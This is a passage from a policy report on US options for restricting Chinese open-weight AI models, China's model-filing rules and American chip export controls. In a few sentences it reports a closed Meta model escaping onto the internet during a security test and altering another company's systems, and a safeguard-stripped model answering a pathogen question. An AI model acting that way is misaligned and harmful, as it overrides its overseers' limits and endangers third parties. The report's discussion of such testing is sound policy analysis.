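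The First Amendment's protection of free speech is a second obstacle. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by Outlook India, said that banning models anyone can find online might violate it. American appeals courts have treated source code as speech, but whether a model's numerical weights count is much less settled. The government would cite the Supreme Court's January 2025 decision upholding the law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market. That decision relied on the app's collection of Americans' data. Qwen gives China no access to such data when it runs on Airbnb's American servers, so the government would need a different justification, such as hidden flaws in the model or its dangerous capabilities.

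A ban also can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The journalist Tony Peng argued that a ban would stop law-abiding American companies from using the models while criminals abroad kept using them. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, answered that most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argued that controls can still work after publication if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

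MacCarthy's answer is convincing for the largest models. Even at four bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights fill 1.4 terabytes, so running it requires an expensive server with many AI chips, while a small Qwen model runs on a laptop. But shutting down American hosts would do little to slow either model's developer, which would keep its chips, staff and domestic customers.

American users would bear more of the immediate burden of restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take six months. According to Just Security, 179 AI companies signed a letter opposing such restrictions, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them.

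#### The Entity List and supply-chain rules

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive American goods, software or technology without a licence. In 2025 officials considered adding several Chinese labs, which would effectively cut off American access to their models, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). But the list controls exports, so it doesn't plainly forbid an American company from downloading a file from a listed lab. A listing would affect American users mostly by making them cautious, since a company that sends code or technical data to a listed lab could break the law. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by October the department had not listed any lab over distillation.

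Commerce can also prohibit dealings in foreign technology that it considers a risk to American supply chains. In 2024 it used this power to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. Such a rule can cover the use of a product as well as its sale, so it is better suited to free weights. But this power comes from the same emergency act, so the exemption for informational materials would complicate its use here too.

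#### Rules for government buyers and contractors

The government has more freedom to decide what it buys. The Defense Department and other agencies already ban Chinese models from their systems, as MacCarthy reported in July, and an order made public in October 2026 removed DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies. The two House committees want to go much further. Their proposals, listed in Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, would bar Chinese models from all federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

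Federal agencies probably bring Chinese labs almost no revenue, so a rule covering only agencies would cost the labs very little. A rule covering contractors could matter more if they found it too much trouble to keep separate systems for government work. Cursor may be an early example. SpaceX, a large government contractor, bought it in August 2026, and Cursor later told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. An American company can drop a model without a legal ban, but Moonshot can't win that company back by making the model safer, because the objection is to where the model comes from.

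#### Liability and disclosure

According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the administration considered in 2025 letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. No host can honestly guarantee that a model has no hidden flaws, so these terms could amount to a ban for cautious hosts. A small company hosting a model for itself, or a host abroad, would be harder to police. The liability would fall on the American host, which can test a model and add safeguards but can't change how the Chinese lab trains the next one.

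The mildest option is to make companies disclose that they use Chinese models. In November the Treasury and a White House office discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb to do this on their websites, according to the Reuters report. Embarrassment might persuade some consumer brands to switch, but they would have little reason to if their competitors used the same models.

### What earlier restrictions did

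DeepSeek has faced restrictions the longest. After one of its models became popular worldwide in January 2025, the US Navy, NASA and several American states barred DeepSeek from official devices or work. Even so, a US government evaluation cited by the National Law Review found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since that month. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier in 2026, and the company plans another model for 2027. The restrictions covered only official use, so they are weak evidence about what a ban on all American business would do.

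South Korea's regulator was more successful. In February 2025 DeepSeek's app was removed from Korean app stores over privacy concerns, and it returned in April after the company revised its privacy policy. DeepSeek was therefore willing to change its product to regain a market, even a fairly small one, when the change was easy and did not affect how it trained its models.

The Commerce Department added Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, to the Entity List in January 2025, alleging that it worked with China's military. eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China's ‘AI Tigers’ With Hong Kong IPO* reported that this limited the company's access to American technology. Z.ai still listed its shares in Hong Kong a year later. It spent a third more on research in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, and it released six versions of its main model in about 11 months. The Entity List restrictions may have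 made this work slower or more expensive, but they clearly did not stop investors from funding it.

In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh reports that a source at a leading Chinese lab told Nikkei Asia that developers feared a law against downloading and deploying their models in the United States. The source thought that removing the models from the internet would be difficult, but that such a law could still discourage their use. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese experts who said that restrictions would not halt China's progress. They had a political reason to say so, but the financial accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai support their claim, because a lab that fears losing future customers can still have enough money to build its next model.

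### Admitting models after a test

Several writers want the United States to set conditions for Chinese models to enter its market instead of banning them. Under a plan published in Just Security, every sufficiently capable model, American or foreign, open or closed, would need to pass a safety assessment before anyone could offer it on the American market. The tests would measure whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and whether it might escape human control. Testing would continue after release, and the government could withdraw a model if someone discovered a new flaw.

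The tester could be CAISI, working through approved auditors, or an industry body under government supervision. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. MacCarthy suggested in July enforcing the rule against foreign developers by having cloud companies and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face check that a foreign open model is certified before hosting it.

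Unlike a ban, this proposal gives a Chinese lab a way into the American market, and so a reason to change its model. Because it treats American and Chinese models alike, it is also easier to defend against a charge of protectionism. CAISI's preliminary analysis of Kimi K3 suggests that the tests are feasible even without the lab's cooperation. Moonshot offered K3 as a paid service for 11 days before it published the weights. Testers could use a similar gap to examine a model before anyone could download it, although a lab could eliminate the gap by releasing the service and the weights on the same day.

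Open weights make the tests harder to design, because users can remove a model's safeguards, sometimes within minutes. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy replied in August that people can also retrain closed models to remove their safeguards, and that the fact that safeguards can be removed is a poor reason to leave them out. He is right that refusals still protect against casual misuse. But the developer of a closed model can monitor customers' use and cut them off, which the developer of an open model can't do once someone has a copy.

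The effect on Chinese development depends on which version of a model the government tests. If it tests the model as released, a lab can pass by making it refuse dangerous requests. If it tests a version without safeguards, the lab would have to leave dangerous material out of the training data, make the model less capable in those areas, or keep the weights private and sell access through a monitored service. Only this stricter test would be likely to influence how a lab builds its models. It would also exclude many of the best open models, including American ones, and the Chinese government might see it as a disguised ban.

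China might refuse to take part, though Just Security argues that it could hardly object in principle, because Beijing already screens AI models before they reach the Chinese public. But that precedent doesn't give a Chinese lab a commercial reason to comply. MiniMax would risk only a few per cent of its budget by staying out, so it would probably accept a test that took a few weeks of work but not one that weakened its main model everywhere. It could also make a compliant version for Americans, as companies did with products under EU rules.

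Some American critics doubt that tests would catch the risks they care about most. The House committees warned that Chinese models can behave in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Uren found this warning vague because any AI system could have hidden problems. A certificate would be most useful for dangers that testers know how to measure, such as skill at hacking, and would do less to reassure someone who suspects a deliberately hidden flaw.

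Anthropic did not sign the industry letter and has taken a position between the two camps. It opposes a blanket ban on open-weight models and supports safety tests for all sufficiently capable ones, but wants measures to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. Just Security objects that such measures would let the government exclude Chinese competitors on the basis of unproven accusations. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells closed models that compete with cheaper open-weight models. Companies on the other side that build on free weights also have a commercial interest.

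### The August 2026 review framework

The Trump administration's review framework of August 2026 does not set a test that models must pass to enter the American market. The White House has not published the framework. According to Axios, developers can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release, under agreed security terms, and the framework states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are public.

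The exclusion followed a campaign by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies, which argued that open models let start-ups compete with a few large labs. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy defended the framework's narrow scope. He said it was a way to cooperate with developers before release and was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, whose use was a separate question of access and procurement. He has a point, since Moonshot doesn't need the American government's goodwill as OpenAI does and would gain nothing from cooperating with a voluntary review.

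MacCarthy objected that a model can do the same damage whether or not its developer publishes the weights. He cited Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, which could then avoid the review even if it had the same fault. He also argued that the exclusion weakens Washington in talks with Beijing, because the United States could have offered market access in exchange for compliance with safety rules.

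This second argument would be stronger if Chinese labs earned more in America. But the exclusion creates an incentive that affects American labs too. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser to the Biden White House, told Axios that it could help Chinese open-source companies. MacCarthy considers the framework voluntary only in name, because officials could use export controls against an American company that refused to cooperate. If he is right, an American lab may have to wait for a government review before releasing a closed model, while a Chinese competitor publishes its model's weights without one.

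## China's rules and the American labs outside its market

Since August 2023, China has required AI models to pass a test before they reach the public. The United States has no such requirement, and the leading American models are not sold in China. China's experience is therefore evidence on whether losing a very large market slows foreign labs and whether pre-release review slows domestic ones.

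### From assessment to filing

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover companies that use generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and universities that develop models without offering them to the public. The first draft would have made every provider apply for a security assessment before launch. The final version requires one only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). The phrase is vague, but it clearly covers a chatbot that anyone can ask about politics.

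A company that wants to launch such a service goes through three steps:

1. It tests the service against a national standard, or hires an outside assessor to do so. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), an early version of the standard from China's cybersecurity standards committee, requires the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance to sign the report.
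2. It files the service with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It also files the algorithm with the CAC's central office, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*.
3. Once the service is live, the company must display the model's name and filing number prominently, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026) explains.

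In practice, a company cannot launch until the regulator accepts its filing. An application that only calls a model someone else has filed needs a simpler local registration.

The CAC's list grew from 64 services in December 2023 to 302 a year later, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). Another 446 services completed the process in 2025. That brought the total to 748, and local offices had registered 435 applications by then, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Most of the companies behind these services and applications do not train frontier models.

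### What the tests measure

The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the current standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 risks and requires companies to write at least 2,000 test questions that cover all of them.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions for each |
|---|---|---|
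| Violations of "socialist core values", from subversion to pornography and false information | 8 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 20 |
| Violations of personal rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine | 2 | 20 |

At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss China at all. In the 2024 version, the model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first set and no more than 5% of a sample from the second.

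Some of the requirements are process rules. Before collecting training data from a source, a company must check a sample, and it can't use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". Assessors then check at least 4,000 items of each type of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. This filtering presumably also affects the Chinese models that Americans download, because they come from the same training runs as the models offered in China.

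The list of 31 risks does not mention hacking skill, help with biological weapons or escape from human control. In 2024, TC260 told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or help create such weapons, but it set no tests for these abilities. A 90% pass rate would also be much too low for these dangers, since a single correct answer about making a pathogen could cause harm.

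### Why American models are absent

Chinese rules would make it hard for an American lab to enter the Chinese market even if it wanted to. Its model would have to give acceptable answers about Chinese politics, and the lab would have to use local data centres and process data in China. Hürriyet Daily News' *Apple AI tools come to China after two-year delay* (2026) describes Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as unlikely to get clearance. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China can have other agencies block it.

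But the labs have also chosen to stay out. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China when it launched it in November 2022, more than eight months before the measures took effect. Anthropic's terms forbid use in China, and in September 2025 the company extended the ban to businesses anywhere that are more than 50% owned by companies from China or other unsupported regions. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic said Chinese law can compel such businesses to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. An executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

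Anthropic's own ban would be enough to keep its model, Claude, out of China, and so would Beijing's filing rules, which require the CAC's acceptance. The absence of American models is therefore poor evidence of how strongly Chinese rules deter foreign labs.

Neither barrier is complete. RTÉ reported that some people in China reach ChatGPT and Claude through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, from July 2026, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. The ban suggests that Alibaba's staff could still use the tool despite Anthropic's own restrictions.

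### Apple's separate version for China

Unlike the AI labs, Apple had a large Chinese business to protect. More than 110 million iPhones in China can run Apple Intelligence, the AI features Apple launched in the United States in autumn 2024. Outside China, Apple has supplemented its own technology with models from OpenAI and Google, but it could not use these in China.

Apple therefore made a second version of Apple Intelligence for China. BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model* described a plan in 2025 in which Apple would keep its own models on the device, Alibaba would filter their output to meet Chinese requirements, and Baidu would handle visual search. The Standard's *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support* cited sources who said that by August 2026 Apple had trained a separate language model for China with Alibaba's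 support.

The CAC approved Apple's service on 15 July 2026, along with those of Samsung and five Chinese phone makers. Apple then needed permits from the industry ministry to put Alibaba's models on its phones. Engadget's *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* reported the permits in October. Developers received a trial version on 4 November. As of 2 December, the public release was due later that month, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026).

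The Chinese version of Apple Intelligence lacks Apple's new Siri assistant and image generator, and its text-generation tools are limited, according to ChinaTechNews' *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). Users can choose to send questions and documents to Alibaba's Qwen. Global Times' *Alibaba, Apple partner to bring Qwen to Apple Intelligence* (2026) reports that this option is for users in China who bought their phones there, or whose phone and Apple account are both set to China. Apple can therefore comply with China's rules without changing what it offers Americans.

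The split delayed Apple by about two years. Zhang Yi, who founded the research firm iiMedia, attributed the delay to compliance costs rather than slow research. City News Service's *Apple says Chinese mainland iPhone AI rollout not official* reported that a software error briefly let some mainland users switch the features on before the approval. This supports Zhang's view, because at least part of the product was evidently working while Apple waited for permission.

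Siegmann and Anderljung expected the cost of training a second model to push some companies towards a single version for every country. Apple trained a second model anyway, presumably because a filtered product built around Qwen would have sold badly elsewhere. But Apple's usual on-device model has only 20 billion parameters, according to Hindustan Times' *Alibaba Qwen and Baidu*, less than 1% of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. If the Chinese model is a similar size, training it cost far less than training a second frontier model would.

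A Chinese lab could use Apple's method in reverse, without changing how it trained its models, by supplying weights to an American company such as Cursor. The American company would add the safeguards American law required, take legal responsibility and sell the result.

### Whether exclusion slowed American labs

American labs do not seem to have suffered much from missing the Chinese market. In the 2026 measurements, their best models were still about three to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. That lead doesn't show how fast the labs would have moved with Chinese customers, but the sums involved suggest the difference would have been small. Anthropic raised $13 billion from investors in the same week it gave up a few hundred million dollars of sales to Chinese-owned companies.

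China has 1.4 billion people, but its rules also did not visibly change how American labs that had decided not to sell there build their frontier models. This supports Bradford's point that a company's dependence on a market matters more than the market's size.

A smaller lab might have much more to lose from exclusion. If sales pay for 80% of a lab's spending and half of those sales are in one country, losing access to that country removes 40% of its budget. A young European or Canadian company that sells mainly to American businesses could be in this position. American sales cover only a few per cent of spending at the Chinese labs that publish accounts, so the experience of American labs in China is a reasonable guide to how exclusion from the United States would affect them.

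Shutting out foreign labs can also strengthen domestic ones. RTÉ reported that the absence of OpenAI's products spurred the growth of Chinese models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. American officials who want to preserve America's AI lead should therefore consider that when Chinese labs are absent from a market, the companies that stay gain customers. In the American market those companies would mostly be American labs, so a ban on Chinese labs might lengthen the lead even if it didn't slow Chinese research.

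### Whether review slowed Chinese labs

Chinese labs such as Z.ai and Moonshot have released strong models in quick succession under a system of pre-release review. Their record is relevant to American policy because Washington has begun its own testing. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) quotes Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warning that such oversight could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". China's experience is good evidence that not every form of pre-release review stops rapid progress.

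China's rules are much weaker evidence about the effects of a review of dangerous capabilities. A Chinese lab can meet most of the content requirements with filters, refusals and cleaner training data, without making its model less capable. It might have to make the model less capable to pass a strict American test for skill at hacking or biology. Carvao also stresses that China's system is closely tied to information control, while the American tests concern national security and cybersecurity.

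The Chinese rules also do not cover research. A lab can train its next model while the regulator considers the current one, so a delay in filing postpones the launch more than the research. American reviews could work the same way. Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, wanted them finished within "a few days or a few weeks", which would barely slow a lab that could keep developing in the meantime.

Chinese companies also helped write the requirements they face. The 2025 standard lists DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's cloud company among its drafters, so it is unlikely to require much that they considered unworkable. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubted that officials could enforce its stricter parts in such a competitive, fast-moving industry. Lenient enforcement may therefore explain some of the Chinese labs' speed.

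### Beijing's plans to keep its best models at home

An American rule that uses market access as leverage depends on Chinese labs wanting to sell abroad and Beijing letting them. The second condition became less certain in the summer of 2026. China's Ministry of Commerce met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The talks covered closed and open models, including unreleased ones. Officials also discussed making the theft or leak of AI technology a national security offence and restricting who may fund Chinese start-ups.

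In July, the participants had not settled the scope of the limits, and it was unclear whether the limits would ever take effect. Chinese legal experts discussed one possible design in May, and an official journal of the Supreme People's Court summarised their discussion. Under this design, developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file them, more advanced technology would undergo a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or inside China.

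Chinese officials acted partly out of fear that Washington might use Mythos, an Anthropic model skilled at finding software flaws, against them. Beijing had taken other steps to keep AI technology in China. In April it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, and in June it tightened its control of overseas deals involving Chinese technology.

Limits on access would hurt Chinese labs commercially, because open weights made their models popular around the world. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by The News International, said that China would have to accept that "some models will eventually become dangerous". Beijing might well accept the commercial loss. Foreign sales have brought the labs little money so far, and Beijing has already discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips despite the cost to Chinese companies. But Chinese labs kept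 publishing strong models after the talks. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights later in July, and by October Z.ai, which had attended the meetings, had a newer open-weight model, GLM-5.3.

If China adopted the tiered plan, the United States could still set conditions on the weaker models that Chinese labs were free to export. It would have no such leverage over the strongest models, because a lab that is barred from selling a model abroad loses nothing when the United States keeps that model out of its market. The FRONTIER Act would not cover those models either.

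The plan would clearly help American safety in one way, because criminals could no longer simply download the most dangerous Chinese models. But CAISI now learns what Chinese models can do by testing the versions that labs release. If the best ones stayed in China, American officials would find it much harder to measure the lead or to know which dangerous abilities Chinese labs had already built.

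## Controls on the export of AI chips

If Beijing keeps its labs' best models at home, a threat to their American sales achieves nothing. But the labs still need chips, and they have trained their models mostly on American ones, so export controls can affect even a lab that sells nothing abroad. The controls also affect development directly, because a lab with too little compute has to train smaller models, run fewer experiments or serve fewer customers. A shortage of chips doesn't make a lab more careful, though. The controls can slow Chinese AI, but they would change how labs build it only if Washington offered chips in return for concessions.

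### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, sorts chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. Nvidia's H100, which many labs used to train their models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

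BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. This stops companies from avoiding the limits by selling several small, powerful chips instead of a large one. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* lists TPP thresholds of 4,800, 2,400 and 1,600, and performance density thresholds of 5.92, 3.2 and 1.6. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China regardless of its performance density, and a weaker chip needs one if its performance density is high enough. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just under these limits. It has a TPP of about 2,370 and a performance density of 2.9, and would have been subject to the controls if it had reached either a TPP of 2,400 or a performance density of 3.2.

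Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. An ordinary export control might not cover a chip that goes straight from Taiwan to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security covers it with the foreign direct product rule, which subjects a foreign-made item to American law if it is the direct product of American technology or software, or of equipment based on American designs. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the rule can apply even if the item contains no American parts and never enters the United States. Advanced chip factories everywhere use American design software and machines, so the rule covers almost every advanced AI chip.

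This is a strong form of extraterritoriality, and foreign companies obey it. Between 2020 and 2024 the German company Bosch shipped about $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and car software to Huawei without the licence the rule required. In June 2026 it agreed to pay a $36 million penalty, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). Bosch sells in the United States and needs American technology, so it had good reason to report itself and pay, whereas a lab in Hangzhou could ignore a fine under the FRONTIER Act.

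A Chinese company can't avoid the controls by buying chips through a foreign subsidiary. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance confirming that the licence requirement depends on where the parent company has its headquarters. Alibaba's Malaysian branch therefore needs a licence, as Alibaba does.

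BIS also restricts the machines that China would need to make its own chips. In December 2024 it extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign-made chipmaking equipment that contains any American chip, and told exporters to presume that all foreign-made chipmaking equipment contains one. Some of these machines need a licence to go anywhere in China, and others need one only to go to listed Chinese factories. In August 2025 BIS ended an exemption for foreign-owned factories in China, saying it would license their existing operations but not expansion or better technology. In February 2026 the American company Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for sending machines to a listed Chinese company through South Korea. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods.

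### From the first controls to the H200

The first broad controls, in October 2022, covered chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and sold the resulting chips to China as the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the originals. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought nearly 240,000 of them in a year. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by replacing the test of link speed with one of performance density. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to make rerouting harder, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The controls have therefore been strict for about a year less than their official starting date suggests.

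Nvidia then sold about 1.5 million H20s in China before the US government required a licence in April 2025. The H20 calculates slowly but has fast memory, so it is poor for training models but good for running finished ones, which is called inference. After the US government allowed sales again in July 2025, the Chinese government restricted purchases.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The formal rule, BIS (2026), followed in January 2026 and moved chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory speed from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. An applicant must show that the sale won't reduce supplies for American customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent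 laboratory in the United States has tested the product. The rule allowed Chinese customers up to half as many H200s as Nvidia sells in the United States, or as many as two million, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*.

The Chinese government was slow to accept these chips, and Chinese companies had bought none by April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reported that they could eventually order the H200, but only for specific institutions and uses. Exporting Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell generation, to China still requires a licence, which BIS refuses by default.

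### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese lab that couldn't buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips could usually rent them from a data centre in Malaysia or Indonesia. Alibaba and ByteDance moved training abroad for this reason, and a data-centre executive in Singapore called it "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers, according to TechSpot's *Alibaba, ByteDance moving AI training offshore*.

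The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted remote access to AI technology in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Trump administration had resisted further controls until a scandal at Nvidia changed the politics, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents chips to Chinese customers. Officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, but the company says its business is lawful.

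Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The number of H100s this represents is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* gives TechCrunch's figure for the limit, about 750 H100s. A Blackwell B300 has nearly four times the total processing performance of an H100, so the limit allows only about 200 B300s.

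DeepSeek-V3's main training run, which used about 2.7 million chip-hours, would take five months on 750 H100s. At the same efficiency, a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, would take more than 12 years. A Chinese lab could therefore still use a foreign data centre of that size to run experiments or train a model like those from 2024, but not to train a frontier model.

#### Customer checks

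The rule makes chip suppliers and data centres find out who uses the chips. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the main duties:

- A supplier must obtain the data centre's records on its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them. If the data centre can't or won't provide these records, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use.
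- A supplier that ships chips without a licence must warn the buyer in writing about the limit.
- A data centre that later starts serving Chinese companies above the limit needs a licence at that point, even if someone else imported the chips.
- Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

BIS adds up the chips in data centres that operate as one pool, so splitting the work between sites doesn't avoid the limit. Using an intermediary doesn't avoid it either. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also counts chips rented by a customer from another country if that customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. The main exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

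Law firms describe the limit slightly differently. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that BIS counts the access of all restricted companies at a data centre, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track each customer group. The difference matters much more to a large data centre with a dozen small Chinese customers than to one that rents thousands of chips to a single lab.

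#### Five countries

Suppliers now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, whoever will use them, because BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted from there. Recipients with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. This exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in those countries, but the limit on serving Chinese customers still applies to them.

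BIS says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them. Malaysia's trade minister said before the rule's release that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. American pressure can lead the countries that host the chips to adopt new rules, as the FAA's rating did in Mexico. China's foreign ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction" and promised countermeasures, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

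#### Legal authority and Congress

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for every part of the rule. BIS had long told cloud companies that renting computing power to users was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to them. It had also asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud services. That request suggests that BIS thought it needed new powers. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. It has not become law, and like all pending bills it will lapse in January 2027.

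In October 2025 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China, but negotiators left it out of the final text that December. Other Senate bills would let Congress review chip export licences, have the Commerce Department track chips, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment.

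Data centres inside the United States are the largest gap in the November rule. According to a May analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), selling a chip to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent, so BIS has few tools to control who rents it. Carnegie also suggests that Washington may have left cloud access open on purpose. Rentals earn money for American firms, let American officials see what Chinese companies are doing, and can be cut off later. BIS will judge licence applications under the new rule case by case, so it could keep some of this leverage. For example, it could let a Chinese lab rent more chips if the lab accepted safety tests, but the rule does not require such a condition.

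### How much compute Chinese companies have

The most complete public estimate comes from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Its analyst Aqib Zakaria added up sales figures, smuggling reports, Chinese production and rented capacity, and converted them into H100-equivalents by comparing calculation speeds.

| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Share of total |
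|---|---|---|---|
| Rented from data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

Nick Corvino's separate estimate for ChinaTalk, based on the work that Chinese companies need to do, such as training models and answering users, was also 2.8 million. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, although Corvino conceded that both figures could be wrong and match only by coincidence. The estimate of rented compute is the weakest, because Zakaria simulated it from reports about individual data centres, with a multiplier for unreported ones, and the large American cloud companies would not tell him how much they rent to Chinese firms.

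Zakaria also thought that delays over long distances would stop Chinese labs from using rented chips for large training runs. This is doubtful, because the chips in a training run mostly communicate with one another inside the data centre, and Alibaba and ByteDance already train models abroad. If rented chips work well for training, the November rule could cut off more than a third of China's compute. The actual loss will be smaller, since some rentals will fall below the limit or get licences.

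#### Smuggling

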